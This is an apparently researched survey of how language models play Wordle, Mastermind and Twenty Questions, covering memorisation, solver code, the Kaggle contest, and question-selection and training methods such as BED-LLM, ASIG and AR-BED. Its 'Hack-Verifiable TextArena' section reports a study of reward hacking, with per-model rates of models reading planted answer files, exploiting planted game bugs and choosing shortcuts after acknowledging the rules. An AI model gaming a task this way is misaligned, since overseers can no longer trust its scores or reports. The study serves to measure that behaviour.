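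The mildest shortcut is having read about strategy. Many articles recommend opening words for Wordle, and Knuth's opening for Mastermind, 1122, is famous. Knowing these openings is of limited help. Good Wordle openings are nearly interchangeable under perfect play. In Mastermind, 1122 yields 2.9 bits of information on average and 1111 only 1.5, but the advice covers a single guess. By the third guess, the game has usually reached a position that only a complete strategy table would include.

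Knowing the list of possible answers helps more. The original Wordle answers are public, and so are the 500 things that Zhang and colleagues used for Twenty Questions. A guesser that knew those 500 things and could always split the remaining candidates evenly would identify any of them in nine questions and name it on the tenth turn, with half its turns unused.

Such lists can also reach a model through other people's training data. *Playing Dialogue-Based Games with Large Language Models* (Polly, 2024) describes a public collection of 9,502 Twenty Questions games generated with GPT-4o. Some of the answers came from the list by Zhang and colleagues, so a model trained on these games may have practised on the same objects that a tester later asks it to find.

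The worst case is a model that already knows the answer to a particular game. Websites publish each day's Wordle answer with its date, so a test that reuses old puzzles and mentions the date may only be testing recall. Testing on each day's new puzzle mostly avoids this, unless the New York Times reuses an old answer or the model can search the web.

*CresOWLve* (2026), a set of puzzles that call for creative use of knowledge, checks for this kind of exposure. The researchers took 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. GPT-4o made three copies of each with a few words changed, and Gemini took multiple-choice quizzes built from these versions. A model that picks the original wording more often than chance has probably seen it before. The researchers also allowed for Gemini's tendency to favour certain positions, since it chose option D 273 times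 and option C only 47. They concluded that Gemini had probably seen the questions in training. This result doesn't show how common the problem is in the whole set, because they tested only the questions where memory was most likely to have helped.

A tester could use this check on published game transcripts. It wouldn't work for a Wordle answer, because a single word has no phrasing to recognise.

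### Changing the words or the rules

If every Mastermind game uses a new random code, a model can't rely on remembered answers, but it can still use remembered strategies. A tester can check for this by replacing the usual colours or digits with unfamiliar symbols. The change doesn't affect the best strategy, so a lower score would suggest that the model had relied on familiar examples, provided it reads the new symbols as easily as the old ones.

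Words are harder to replace. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word endings, favours rare words because a model is less likely to have memorised their forms. Invented words would rule out memorisation entirely, but when earlier researchers asked models to inflect them, the models tended to give the form of a common real word instead. An invented Wordle answer would cause a similar problem, and it would also be unfair unless the prompt said that the answer might not be a real word.

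Rare words raise a different problem, because they make Wordle harder even for a model that has never seen the answer list. It would be better to compare published answers with unpublished words that are equally common. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the published answers and always wins with those, and wins with the others at its ordinary rate *t*. Its win rate on the published list is then

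*m* + (1 − *m*) × *t*.

If it wins 60% of games with published answers and 50% with the matched words, *m* is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 20%. If the words were not matched, a difference in vocabulary between the two sets could explain the entire ten-point gap.

New rules can also prevent a model from replaying a familiar game. For example, a tester could swap the meanings of the black and white pegs in Mastermind. Each reply would contain the same information, but a model might do worse because it had relied on memory or because it had trouble following an unusual instruction. Explaining the new rule with a few worked replies, and checking that the model can score a guess correctly, would help to distinguish these causes.

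Nobody seems to have directly compared ordinary and altered versions of these three games in a published study, so it is unknown how much memory affects the results. Repeated opening guesses are weak evidence of memory, because they can also come from the prompt. For example, a Wordle prompt that explains the rules with CRANE may well produce many games that start with CRANE. *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing benchmark, lists the words that models use most often in their first five guesses and tests whether a different prompt changes them.

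### A short program that plays Mastermind

A model that can run code doesn't need to remember a strategy. This Python program lists the codes that fit the replies so far and applies the greedy rule:

```python
from itertools import product
from collections import Counter
from math import log2

codes = list(product("123456", repeat=4))

def reply(code, guess):
    black = sum(c == g for c, g in zip(code, guess))
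    both = sum((Counter(code) & Counter(guess)).values())
    return black, both - black

def gain(guess, left):
    sizes = Counter(reply(c, guess) for c in left).values()
    average = sum(n * log2(n) for n in sizes) / len(left)
    return round(log2(len(left)) - average, 9)

def next_guess(history):
    left = [c for c in codes
            if all(reply(c, g) == r for g, r in history)]
    return max(codes, key=lambda g: (gain(g, left), g in left))
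```

The history is a list of guesses with their replies. If two guesses are equally informative, the program picks one that could be the secret, so it guesses the code once only one possibility is left. It opens with 1234, which gives 3.06 bits of information on average, slightly more than Knuth's 1122. On the first turn it compares about 1.7 million pairs of codes, which takes an ordinary computer well under a minute.

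Programs can play the other games too. *Graph-Based Inference for Feedback-Driven Word Deduction* (2026) presents a solver for Jotto, a relative of Wordle that gives only the number of matching letters. The solver needs fewer guesses when the words are longer. A program that plays Twenty Questions needs a table of answers to questions about each object. According to Polly, researchers in 2018 used 500 questions about 1,000 famous people to train a small neural network, which won over 90% of its games. The commercial 20Q toy uses a similar table, with weights linking objects to questions.

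One view is that letting a model use such a program invalidates the test. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o misread the counts in most of its failed number games, and a program would hide this weakness completely. The score would then depend on whether the model could write a short program, and similar programs probably appear many times in its training data. Any model that could write one would play almost perfectly, so the game would no longer separate good models from better ones.

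The opposite view is that choosing the right tool is part of the ability being tested. People who use models as agents usually let them run code, and a person with a hundred Mastermind codes to break would sensibly write a program. The model still has to recognize that a program suits the problem, code the rules correctly and act on the output. A Wordle program that mishandles repeated letters, for example, could eliminate the correct answer.

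Both views are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. A tester who wants to know how well a model combines clues should turn code off. Allowing code makes sense in a test of agents, but it makes Mastermind very easy. A harder test would make the model work out the rules or where to get the data. Results with and without code don't belong in the same ranking.

A reasoning model without code execution can still use the method a program would. In a small Mastermind game, it can write out the 120 possible codes and cross them off one by one. This is legitimate inference, but it works only while the list fits within the model's token limit, so the conditions with and without code execution differ more when the answer space is larger.

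### The 2024 Kaggle contest

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, held a Twenty Questions contest for small language models in 2024. Kumar describes the format in *Large Language Models(LLM) for Automating 20 Questions Game*. Each game was between two pairs of bots, drawn at random from those with similar skill ratings. One bot in each pair was the guesser and the other was the answerer. A win raised both partners' ratings, and a loss lowered them.

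In most tests of these games, the tester supplies the answerer. Here other competitors supplied it, and the answerer's goal was for its partner to win. Polly reports that entrants soon found they didn't need a language model. If both bots have a large dictionary, the guesser can use the alphabetical trick, which is to ask whether the secret comes before a given word and so halve the list with each question. Sixteen questions are enough to find one word among 50,000.

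The rules allow these questions, and any answerer could in principle reply to them. But small models are unreliable with spelling, so the method works best when the answerer also recognises the question and passes it to a program. Pairing was random, so an entrant couldn't count on having such a partner, and a bot's rating must have depended partly on how many other entrants supported the same kind of question.

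The winning approaches often combined methods. Some hybrid bots started with a fixed tree of questions and switched to a language model later in the game. *A Kaggle Competition Approach with Large Language Models*, by an entrant who chose to use only a language model, reports that this entry didn't lead and that most of the top entries used more complex strategies.

The contest's limits also favoured programs. Each bot had one modest graphics card, 16 GB of memory and 60 seconds per round, with 300 seconds in reserve. The model-only entrant had to use Llama 3.1 8B, and a late reply or anything other than yes or no ended the game. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how larger models would have done against programs.

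Even when two players haven't agreed on a signal, their win rate may not show which of them is responsible for the result. When Polly trained only the guesser, win rates rose slightly. When it trained both players and showed the answerer one question at a time, the small model Phi-3-mini won 24.3% of its games, 3.6 times its original rate. More accurate answers could explain much of that increase. To measure the guesser alone, a tester has to use the same answerer for every guesser and ban questions about spelling or alphabetical order.

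### Hack-Verifiable TextArena

An agent with access to files may find the answer, or a fault in the game that lets it win. Using such a shortcut to get a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how often models do this. In May 2026 the team released Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which adds a simulated file system to games from TextArena.

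The researchers planted a file containing the answer in 13 single-player games, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Mastermind and Hangman. In five games, including Wordle, they also planted a bug in the game's code. A program records when a player opens the answer file or exploits the bug, so nobody has to judge this from a transcript. The main measure is the hack rate, the share of runs with at least one recorded shortcut. A run can be one game or several in a row.

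For Wordle, the researchers reduced the limit from six guesses to five, four, three and two. They gave each of five models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6) ten single-game runs at each limit. Hack rates generally rose as the limit fell, and also when two other puzzles became harder. With ten runs, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 points, so the overall trend is better evidence than any one model's change from one limit to the next.

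Even a perfect player wins only about 5% of games with two guesses, so the result shows what models do when they have almost no chance of winning without a shortcut. The prompt gave them access to the files and didn't forbid them to look.

Across Wordle and the two other puzzles, hack rates fell when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rules, and fell further when it explicitly banned hacking, but they didn't reach zero. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less under the threat.

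Roth and colleagues tested whether hacking recurs by having three models each play 20 runs of ten Wordle games, with the earlier games in a run kept in context. The first hack often came only after several games, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. The researchers call hacking "addictive". The pattern may have simpler causes, since a model that has found an answer file can look in the same place in the next game, and runs with at least one hack tend to come from the models that hack most often.

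The two remaining models, Qwen and Kimi, never hacked in this ten-game test. In another test, with 30 runs per setting, they opened the answer file every time the prompt gave its location and never when they would have had to find it. Opening a file that the prompt points to is weak evidence of intent to cheat. Roth and colleagues accept that a recorded hack can result from curiosity, but they also found written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules and then chose the shortcut.

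In the full comparison, 12 models played runs of three games. The table shows hack rates for seven of those models, based on at most 55 runs per model for the answer file and 25 for the bugs.

| Model | Opened the answer file | Exploited a bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% |
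| o3 | 29.1% | 35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% |

A model can have a low rate in one column and a much higher one in the other. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file but exploited bugs in more than a quarter of its runs. Gemini exploited bugs least often of all 12 models, but in two-player games it read its opponent's private instructions in 34% of runs. Some bug use may be accidental, since a weak player can make an illegal move by mistake and the game may accept it.

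Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won the games in which it didn't hack. When an answer file was present, Grok 4.1 Fast won 66% of these games and GPT-5.4 won 60%, but the comparison may favor Grok. If a model looks for the answer mainly when it is losing, leaving out those games removes many of its likely losses. To compare how well the models play without hacking, a tester would have to rerun the same games with no answer within reach.

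## Better questions by calculation and by training

When a model guesses poorly, a program can calculate the value of each question during the game, or training can teach the model to ask better questions unaided. Much of the work on both methods draws on Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics in which a scientist chooses the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In a guessing game, each question is an experiment and the reply is its result.

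In Mastermind a program can do this calculation alone, but in ordinary Twenty Questions the language model has to list possible answers and supply the reply to each question for every answer on the list.

### BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a method that gets both from the model without any training. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model lists things that could be the answer. It checks each one against every earlier reply, and the program drops those that don't fit. The program treats the rest as equally likely.
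2. The model reads this list and proposes several questions that might divide it.
3. For each question and each candidate, the model gives the probability that the reply would be yes if that candidate were the answer.
4. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the best one.
5. The program records the reply and keeps the candidates that still fit for the next turn.

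If only one candidate is left, the method names it. For the fourth step, let *p*ₙ be the probability of a yes for candidate *n*, let *p̄* be the average over all *N* candidates, and let *h*(*p*) be the entropy of a yes-or-no reply whose chance of being yes is *p*. Then

expected gain = *h*(*p̄*) − (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*p*ₙ).

The first term is the guesser's current uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden answer. In an example with made-up numbers, the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Banksy. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who the person is would hardly help predict the reply.

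Several earlier methods used only the first term, so they would have rated these two questions almost equally. The second term uses the same probabilities as the first, so leaving it out saves no work.

The check in the first step is necessary because models list candidates they should have ruled out. In one game, the answers had established that the person was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 candidates included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis.

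Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. These are GPT-4o's success rates with the full method and with parts of it changed. The standard errors are between 2.6 and 5 points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
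| BED-LLM with only the first term | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without the check on candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The second-last row gives the best evidence about choosing questions. In that row, the model checked candidates and proposed questions in the same way, but chose a question by its own judgement instead of by calculation. Choosing by calculation scored 22 to 36 points higher, so GPT-4o could think of good questions but often failed to recognise the best one.

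Without the check, the method did worse than a plain prompt on animals and things. A precise calculation helps little if it is about answers the replies have already ruled out.

The researchers also scored these games generously, counting the method's leading candidate after each turn as a guess that didn't use up a turn. BED-LLM's leading candidate has passed the check and the plain prompt's hasn't, so part of the gap between them may come from better final guesses rather than better questions.

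BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over a plain prompt across all six models and three categories. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 8% to 63% on animals but only from 10% to 26% on things. A small model may not include the right object in its list of candidates, and the calculation can only select from that list.

The method also produced better film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five questions each, though the gain was smaller. On this task, the version with only the first term did no better than a plain prompt. It does not penalise a question about someone's favourite ice cream, whose reply is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

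### Posterior sampling in Wordle

Posterior sampling needs less computation because it considers only one candidate at a time. The player draws an answer at random, weighted by how likely each one currently is, and acts as though it were correct. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* uses language models to do this in its letter-by-letter version of Wordle.

In ordinary Wordle with equally likely answers, the method amounts to guessing a random word from those that fit the feedback so far. The simulated guesser that Kocakir and Ugurdag used for Bulls and Cows played the same way.

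Posterior sampling avoids contradictions if the model tracks the consistent set correctly, but it picks a candidate at random without comparing the value of different guesses. In the _IGHT position, for example, it would name one candidate after another and never play FILMS.

### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Collaborative Battleship, in which a program can take over asking questions and making inferences separately. Four ships are hidden on an 8 × 8 board. One player, the Captain, has 40 shots to sink them and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions.

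The program keeps a large sample of boards that could still be the real one. When the Captain considers a question such as "Is there a ship in row C?", a language model translates it into a short piece of Python, and the program runs this code on every sampled board. The share of boards for which the code returns yes gives the chance of a yes. The researchers assume that 10% of replies are wrong, so a question can provide at most 0.53 bits of information.

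They added three kinds of help to the Captain:

- For questions, the model proposes up to ten and the program picks the most informative.
- For shots, the program fires at the square that contains a ship on the most boards, after weighting the boards by how well they fit the replies.
- To decide between the two, the program compares the best shot available now with the best one it expects after a question. It multiplies the later chance of a hit by 0.95 and asks only if that figure is still higher.

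The table gives the average score over 54 games. The score combines the share of ship squares that the Captain hit with the share of shots that hit a ship, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | No help | Questions | Shots | Questions and shots | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |

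With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout needed fewer shots than GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same boards, with ties decided by score. It also beat 42 human players in about 82% of comparisons. The 54 games cost $1.44 with Llama and $143.83 with GPT-5 playing alone.

But much of the improvement came from the program. Llama alone had scored 0.37, even with its questions. A version of the program that asked no questions and used no language model scored 0.614, almost the same as the human average of 0.615. When the program chose the shots, adding Llama's own questions raised the score to 0.69, and better questions raised it to 0.74.

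Better questions hardly helped while Llama still chose its own shots. The average information per question nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, yet the score rose by less than 0.03. Llama got useful replies but failed to use them to work out where to fire. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from any of the help, presumably because its reasoning already provided most of the same benefit.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, using 100 characters, eight yes-or-no questions and one guess. Help with choosing questions and guessing raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama's from 30% to 72%. Eight perfect questions can distinguish 256 characters, so even the improved players lost games they could have won.

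In both games, the researchers could list every possible answer, by writing a program to generate every legal board in one and using a complete list of characters in the other. Most tasks don't allow this. Someone trying to find out why a refrigerator is beeping has no such list, and would have to rely on candidates the model proposes, as BED-LLM does.

### Training on the result, or on growing belief

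Training moves the computation to before the game. *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, by Tajwar and colleagues, introduced PAPRIKA, a method that uses a group of games that includes Twenty Questions, Guess My City, Wordle, Mastermind, a murder mystery and a customer-service task. The model learns from finished games, and the training favours those with better results, although a game's result doesn't directly show which questions were good.

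Auzina and colleagues add a reward on every turn. During training, the program knows the hidden word and can read off the probability *b* that the model gives to it. After turn *t*, the change in belief is

Δ*t* = log *b*ₜ − log *b*ₜ₋₁.

The model's reward is the result of the game, plus 0.1 × Δ*t* when Δ*t* is positive, minus penalties for repeated questions, bad formatting and extra turns. If a reply doubles the probability of the right word, Δ*t* is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the bonus is about 0.07. Training collapsed when the researchers raised the weight on Δ*t* from 0.1 to 0.5 or more.

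All the models in this comparison first learned from example games. Some then trained on results alone, and others also received the belief reward. The figures are success rates on 433 hidden words that the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | Example games only | Trained on results | With belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

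The belief reward added eight or nine points at both model sizes. The models also learned faster to stop repeating questions. The larger model still won between 31% and 38% of its games when other models replaced the answerer from training, so it hadn't just adapted to one answerer's habits.

This reward does depend on luck. Suppose the answer is the penguin, out of the same eight equally likely animals. "Is it the penguin?" raises the right answer's probability from 1/8 to 1, so the reward is log 8 ≈ 2.08, while the reward for "Is it a mammal?" is only 0.69. If the answer is any other animal, the reward for the penguin question is just 0.13. Its average reward over all eight animals is 0.38, which is its expected information gain of 0.54 bits converted to nats.

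### ASIG: the model estimates its own reward

A program can remove this luck by rewarding the expected information gain directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ASIG. Amortising a calculation here means doing it during training so that the finished model can play without it.

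ASIG calculates information gain much as BED-LLM does, using candidates and probabilities from the model being trained. It also scores the results of the current question and the next two, giving five points for a correct guess and minus one for any other turn. The model rarely guessed an answer at first, so the researchers trained it on results alone for the first half of training, then added the reward for information gain.

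The training used 1,000 answers in 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and furniture. The test used 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories absent from training.

| Model | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

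ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate. The larger model gained only 4.2 and 1.8 points, and repeated runs varied by 1 to 4 points. The trained models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. In this experiment, BED-LLM used 15 candidates and 15 questions, so it had to evaluate 225 pairs on every turn.

After training, the smaller model named specific candidates earlier and more often, while the larger one named them about as often as before. This may explain much of the difference between the two sizes. A model can't win without naming a candidate, however good its other questions are, so training may have helped the smaller model largely by getting it to guess more.

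BED-LLM's results are also much lower here than in the original paper. On the same 100 animals, Choudhury and colleagues reported 63% with Llama-3.1-8B, while Hartmann and colleagues measured 26.4% with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The later study also used a reimplementation, and the original allowed free guesses. Comparisons with BED-LLM therefore depend heavily on the implementation and setup.

### AR-BED: an outside judge and 200 animals

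Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, take the estimate away from the model that is learning. Their method, AR-BED, uses a fixed list of 200 animals and has GPT-5 estimate how each animal would reply to each question. The player, a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4, writes some reasoning and then a question. Its reward is

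*r* = Σ_θ *p*(θ | *h*) Σ_y *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) [log *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *h*, *x*)].

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *x* is the new question, θ is one of the 200 animals, and *y* is the reply, which can be yes, no or maybe. *p*(θ | *h*) is the current probability that the animal is θ, and *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) is GPT-5's estimate of the probability of reply *y* for that animal. *p*(*y* | *h*, *x*) is the average of those estimates over all the animals, weighted by each animal's current probability.

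This is the same expected information gain that BED-LLM calculates, extended to three replies and unequal probabilities. A question scores log 2 ≈ 0.69 if the answer is definitely yes for animals with half the total probability and definitely no for the rest. The formula doesn't use the hidden animal, so a question can't score higher through luck.

For each position in a game, the model writes eight attempts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Only 100 of the 200 animals served as hidden answers in training. After training, the model plays without the list or GPT-5's estimates.

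Kriz and colleagues ran BED-LLM and AR-BED on the same Gemma model and found that BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds per game, about 61 times as long as AR-BED's 38.9. AR-BED also found the hidden answer more often in most of the categories they tested. It solved 43.3% of games with animals it hadn't trained on, 40.7% with plants and 17.3% with celebrities, each over 150 games, with a standard error of three or four points.

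Reasoning alone didn't produce this improvement. The untrained model did worse in every category when it reasoned before asking. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but fell below the untrained model on plants.

To test whether removing luck from the reward helped, the researchers trained another version on the gain that each reply actually brought. The version trained on expected gain did better on animals, solving 43.3% of games compared with 34.0%, but worse on celebrities, solving 17.3% compared with 23.3%.

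They also tried rewarding a question for information gained on later turns. This helped in an artificial medical game where one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests will work. After five tests, a model trained to look two steps ahead could identify 75.0% of diseases, compared with 30.2% for one trained on immediate gain. In Twenty Questions, the same change raised the average gain per question, roughly 0.3, by only about 0.01. This fits the earlier evidence that guessing games need little planning.

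### What happens when the list contains only mammals

The reward depends on the list as well as the formula. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with 100 varied animals and another with 100 mammals. The prompt gave the category as "animals" for both models.

If every candidate is a mammal, the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is always yes, so asking it earns no reward. Training therefore didn't encourage the second model to learn one of the best opening questions for animals. It solved 16.7% of the animal games, compared with 41.3% for the first. On animals that weren't mammals, it did worse than a model with no training.

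More surprisingly, the mammal model also did worse than the first model on unfamiliar mammals. Kriz and colleagues suggest that a model trained on varied animals learns to consider more features, which help it tell even mammals apart. The mammal model was also worse on plants, celebrities and countries.

A longer list helped in some categories. Lengthening the list from 100 animals to 200 raised the success rate on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%. The rate on animals rose by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

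The list of 200 animals also contains duplicates and too many tigers. Twelve entries are tigers, including both the Siberian tiger and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal, and "honey bee" and "honeybee" are separate entries. Every entry starts with equal probability, so tigers get 6% of the total, and the model earns extra reward for telling them apart.

### Do the skills carry over?

If guessing games exercise a general ability to gather information, training on them should help with unfamiliar tasks. New categories are the easiest test because the rules stay the same. A player who moves from animals to plants still asks yes-or-no questions, must still avoid repeating itself, and still wins by naming a single thing. ASIG and AR-BED both pass this test to some extent.

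Other games are a harder test. Auzina and colleagues trained models only on Twenty Questions, then compared those that received belief rewards with those trained on results alone. At the 4B size, the belief-trained model was ahead by 12.6 percentage points in Guess My City, 28.5 in a murder mystery with five suspects, and 11.1 in the customer-service task. At 1.7B, the gains were 3.6, 24.5 and 5.1 points. These gains are the strongest evidence here for a general skill, since customer service requires different knowledge and has no fixed list of answers.

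All of these tasks involve conversation, so success in them doesn't show that a model can combine the counts given as feedback in Mastermind. ORBIT's improvement on Mastermind after training on Wordle, Hangman and other games is better evidence of that ability.

PAPRIKA training did not clearly transfer to the 40-city experiment by Pedrozo and colleagues. When the list was hidden, the PAPRIKA-trained Llama model won no more games than the original, though it used slightly fewer turns. Its training had included Guess My City, which should have given it an advantage.

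### Medical questions

Separate teams also tested ASIG and AR-BED on MediQ, in very different ways. In this benchmark, the model questions a simulated patient before someone chooses among four answers to a medical question.

Hartmann and colleagues tested models on MediQ that they had trained on ordinary Twenty Questions, with no medical training. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the 14B model's from 54.1% to 54.2%. Even if they used all 1,412 MediQ cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. Stopping too early led to fewer wrong answers from the smaller model, but slightly more from the larger one.

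Kriz and colleagues report a larger gain, but from a model trained for medicine. They made a version of Twenty Questions about diseases of the skin, nerves and digestive system, with a list of 50 diseases for each, and trained a separate copy of Gemma on it instead of using the animal-trained model. In the test, the new model asked five questions, GPT-5 replied as the patient, and a separate run of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

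| Cases | Untrained | AR-BED | Extra correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 skin diseases absent from the training list | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 | 4 |
| 92 cases from other specialties | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 | 5 |

The ± figures are standard errors. If the two models had seen different patients, the differences of 4.2 and 5.4 points would each be only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Pooling the groups gives 173 correct diagnoses out of 187 instead of 164, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors.

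The models saw the same patients, so a case-by-case comparison could be more convincing. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the trained model gained nine cases and lost none, but quite plausible if it gained 20 and lost 11. GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher average probability after the trained model's questions. This result also favors the trained model, but it comes from the same conversations.

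The standard errors account only for the choice of cases, not for variation between training runs. Training the model again could give a larger gain or none. The scores also start high because GPT-5 makes the diagnosis. Testing GPT-5 without the questions and replies would show how much its accuracy depends on them.

This experiment therefore supports a narrower kind of transfer, from yes-or-no games about diseases to open questions about patients. Hartmann and colleagues ran a better test of whether ordinary Twenty Questions teaches medical questioning, and found almost no effect on accuracy.

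Auzina, Hartmann, Kriz and their colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, and ASIG's gains were much smaller at 14 billion than at 7 billion. GPT-5 also benefited little from calculation in Battleship. A stronger model may already have the habits that this training teaches, so the large gains of small models are poor evidence of how much the same methods would help the best models of late 2026.

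## How the games compare as benchmarks for the strongest models

A benchmark can rank the strongest models only if they lose different numbers of games. It is saturated when they all score close to the maximum. Ordinary Wordle and four-peg Mastermind are nearly saturated. Twenty Questions is much further from saturation, but its scores are low partly for reasons unrelated to how well the guesser plays.

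| | Wordle | Mastermind | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room left at the top | Little: GPT-5 won 94% of games with rare words | Very little with four pegs, more with long codes | Plenty: GPT-5 found 42% of 200 objects |
| Power to separate strong models | Weak by win rate | Weak by win rate, better by average number of guesses | Good with 1,000 games, weak with 50 |
| Main source of noise | Which words the tester picks | Luck with individual codes | Which objects the tester picks, and odd replies |
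| Model calls per game | Up to 6 | Usually up to 12 | Up to 20 by the guesser and 20 by the answerer |
| Exact baseline | Yes, for a known word list | Yes, for the board game | Only with a fixed list and known replies |
| Needs a model as answerer | No | No | Usually |
| Exposure to memory | Published answer lists | Low, since codes are random | Published object lists |
| Exposure to code | A short program plays almost perfectly | A short program plays almost perfectly | Low, unless the guesser has a word list and may ask about spelling |

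The 42% figure comes from Huang and colleagues. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. These scores therefore show what a leading model could do more than a year ago. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 may do far better.

Wordle and Mastermind are also cheap to run. In one example from Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 4 solved a Wordle game in four turns for $0.23. Twenty Questions costs more because a second model has to answer, and some versions add a third model to check the questions.

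### Wordle: six losses against nine

Snorkel AI's benchmark, SnorkelWordle, consists of 100 five-letter words that seldom occur in Google's collection of scanned books. The model has the usual six guesses. The company has since archived the benchmark, and no model from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families is on its leaderboard. These are some of the 21 entries:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
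| GPT-5 | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% |
| o3-mini | 90% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% |

The leaderboard clearly separates models that reason from models that don't. Kimi-K2-Thinking won 31 points more than Kimi-K2, which is about five standard errors. At the top it separates very little. A win rate *p* measured over *n* independent games has a standard error of

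√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

GPT-5's score of 94% over 100 games has a standard error of 2.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's 91% has a standard error of 2.9 points. The three-point gap between them has a standard error of √(2.4² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.7 points, which is larger than the gap. Even GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, in eighth place, is only 1.5 standard errors. If the true gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were three points, each model would have to play about 600 games for the gap to reach two standard errors.

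A tester can use fewer games by having both models play the same words and comparing the results word by word. Only the words that one model wins and the other loses help show which is better. GPT-5 lost six words and Gemini 3 Pro lost nine, so the number of games saved depends on how many of those losses were on the same words.

| | Lost by both | Lost only by GPT-5 | Lost only by Gemini 3 Pro | Standard error of the gap |
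|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many shared losses as possible | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1.7 points |
| No shared losses | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3.9 points |

In the better case, the noise falls by more than half, but the models differ on only three words, all of which GPT-5 wins. When two equally good players differ on three words, one or the other wins all three a quarter of the time. If the same pattern held over 200 words, GPT-5 would win all six of the words on which the models differed. A result that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

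Some of the published scores can't come from exactly 100 games. o3's leaderboard score of 92.9% could be 92 wins out of 99, and Llama's 10.2% could be 10 out of 98, so a few games seem to be missing. If the model gave no usable guess in those games, leaving them out would raise its score. It would also mean that the models weren't all scored on the same words.

It is also unclear how far 94% is from the best possible result. The best strategy for the original 2,315 answers always wins within five guesses, but a player who doesn't know the tester's list has to allow for every word in the dictionary, including many rare words that differ from several others by a single letter. GPT-5's six losses may include words that even an excellent player would often miss.

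### Mastermind: longer codes or fewer guesses

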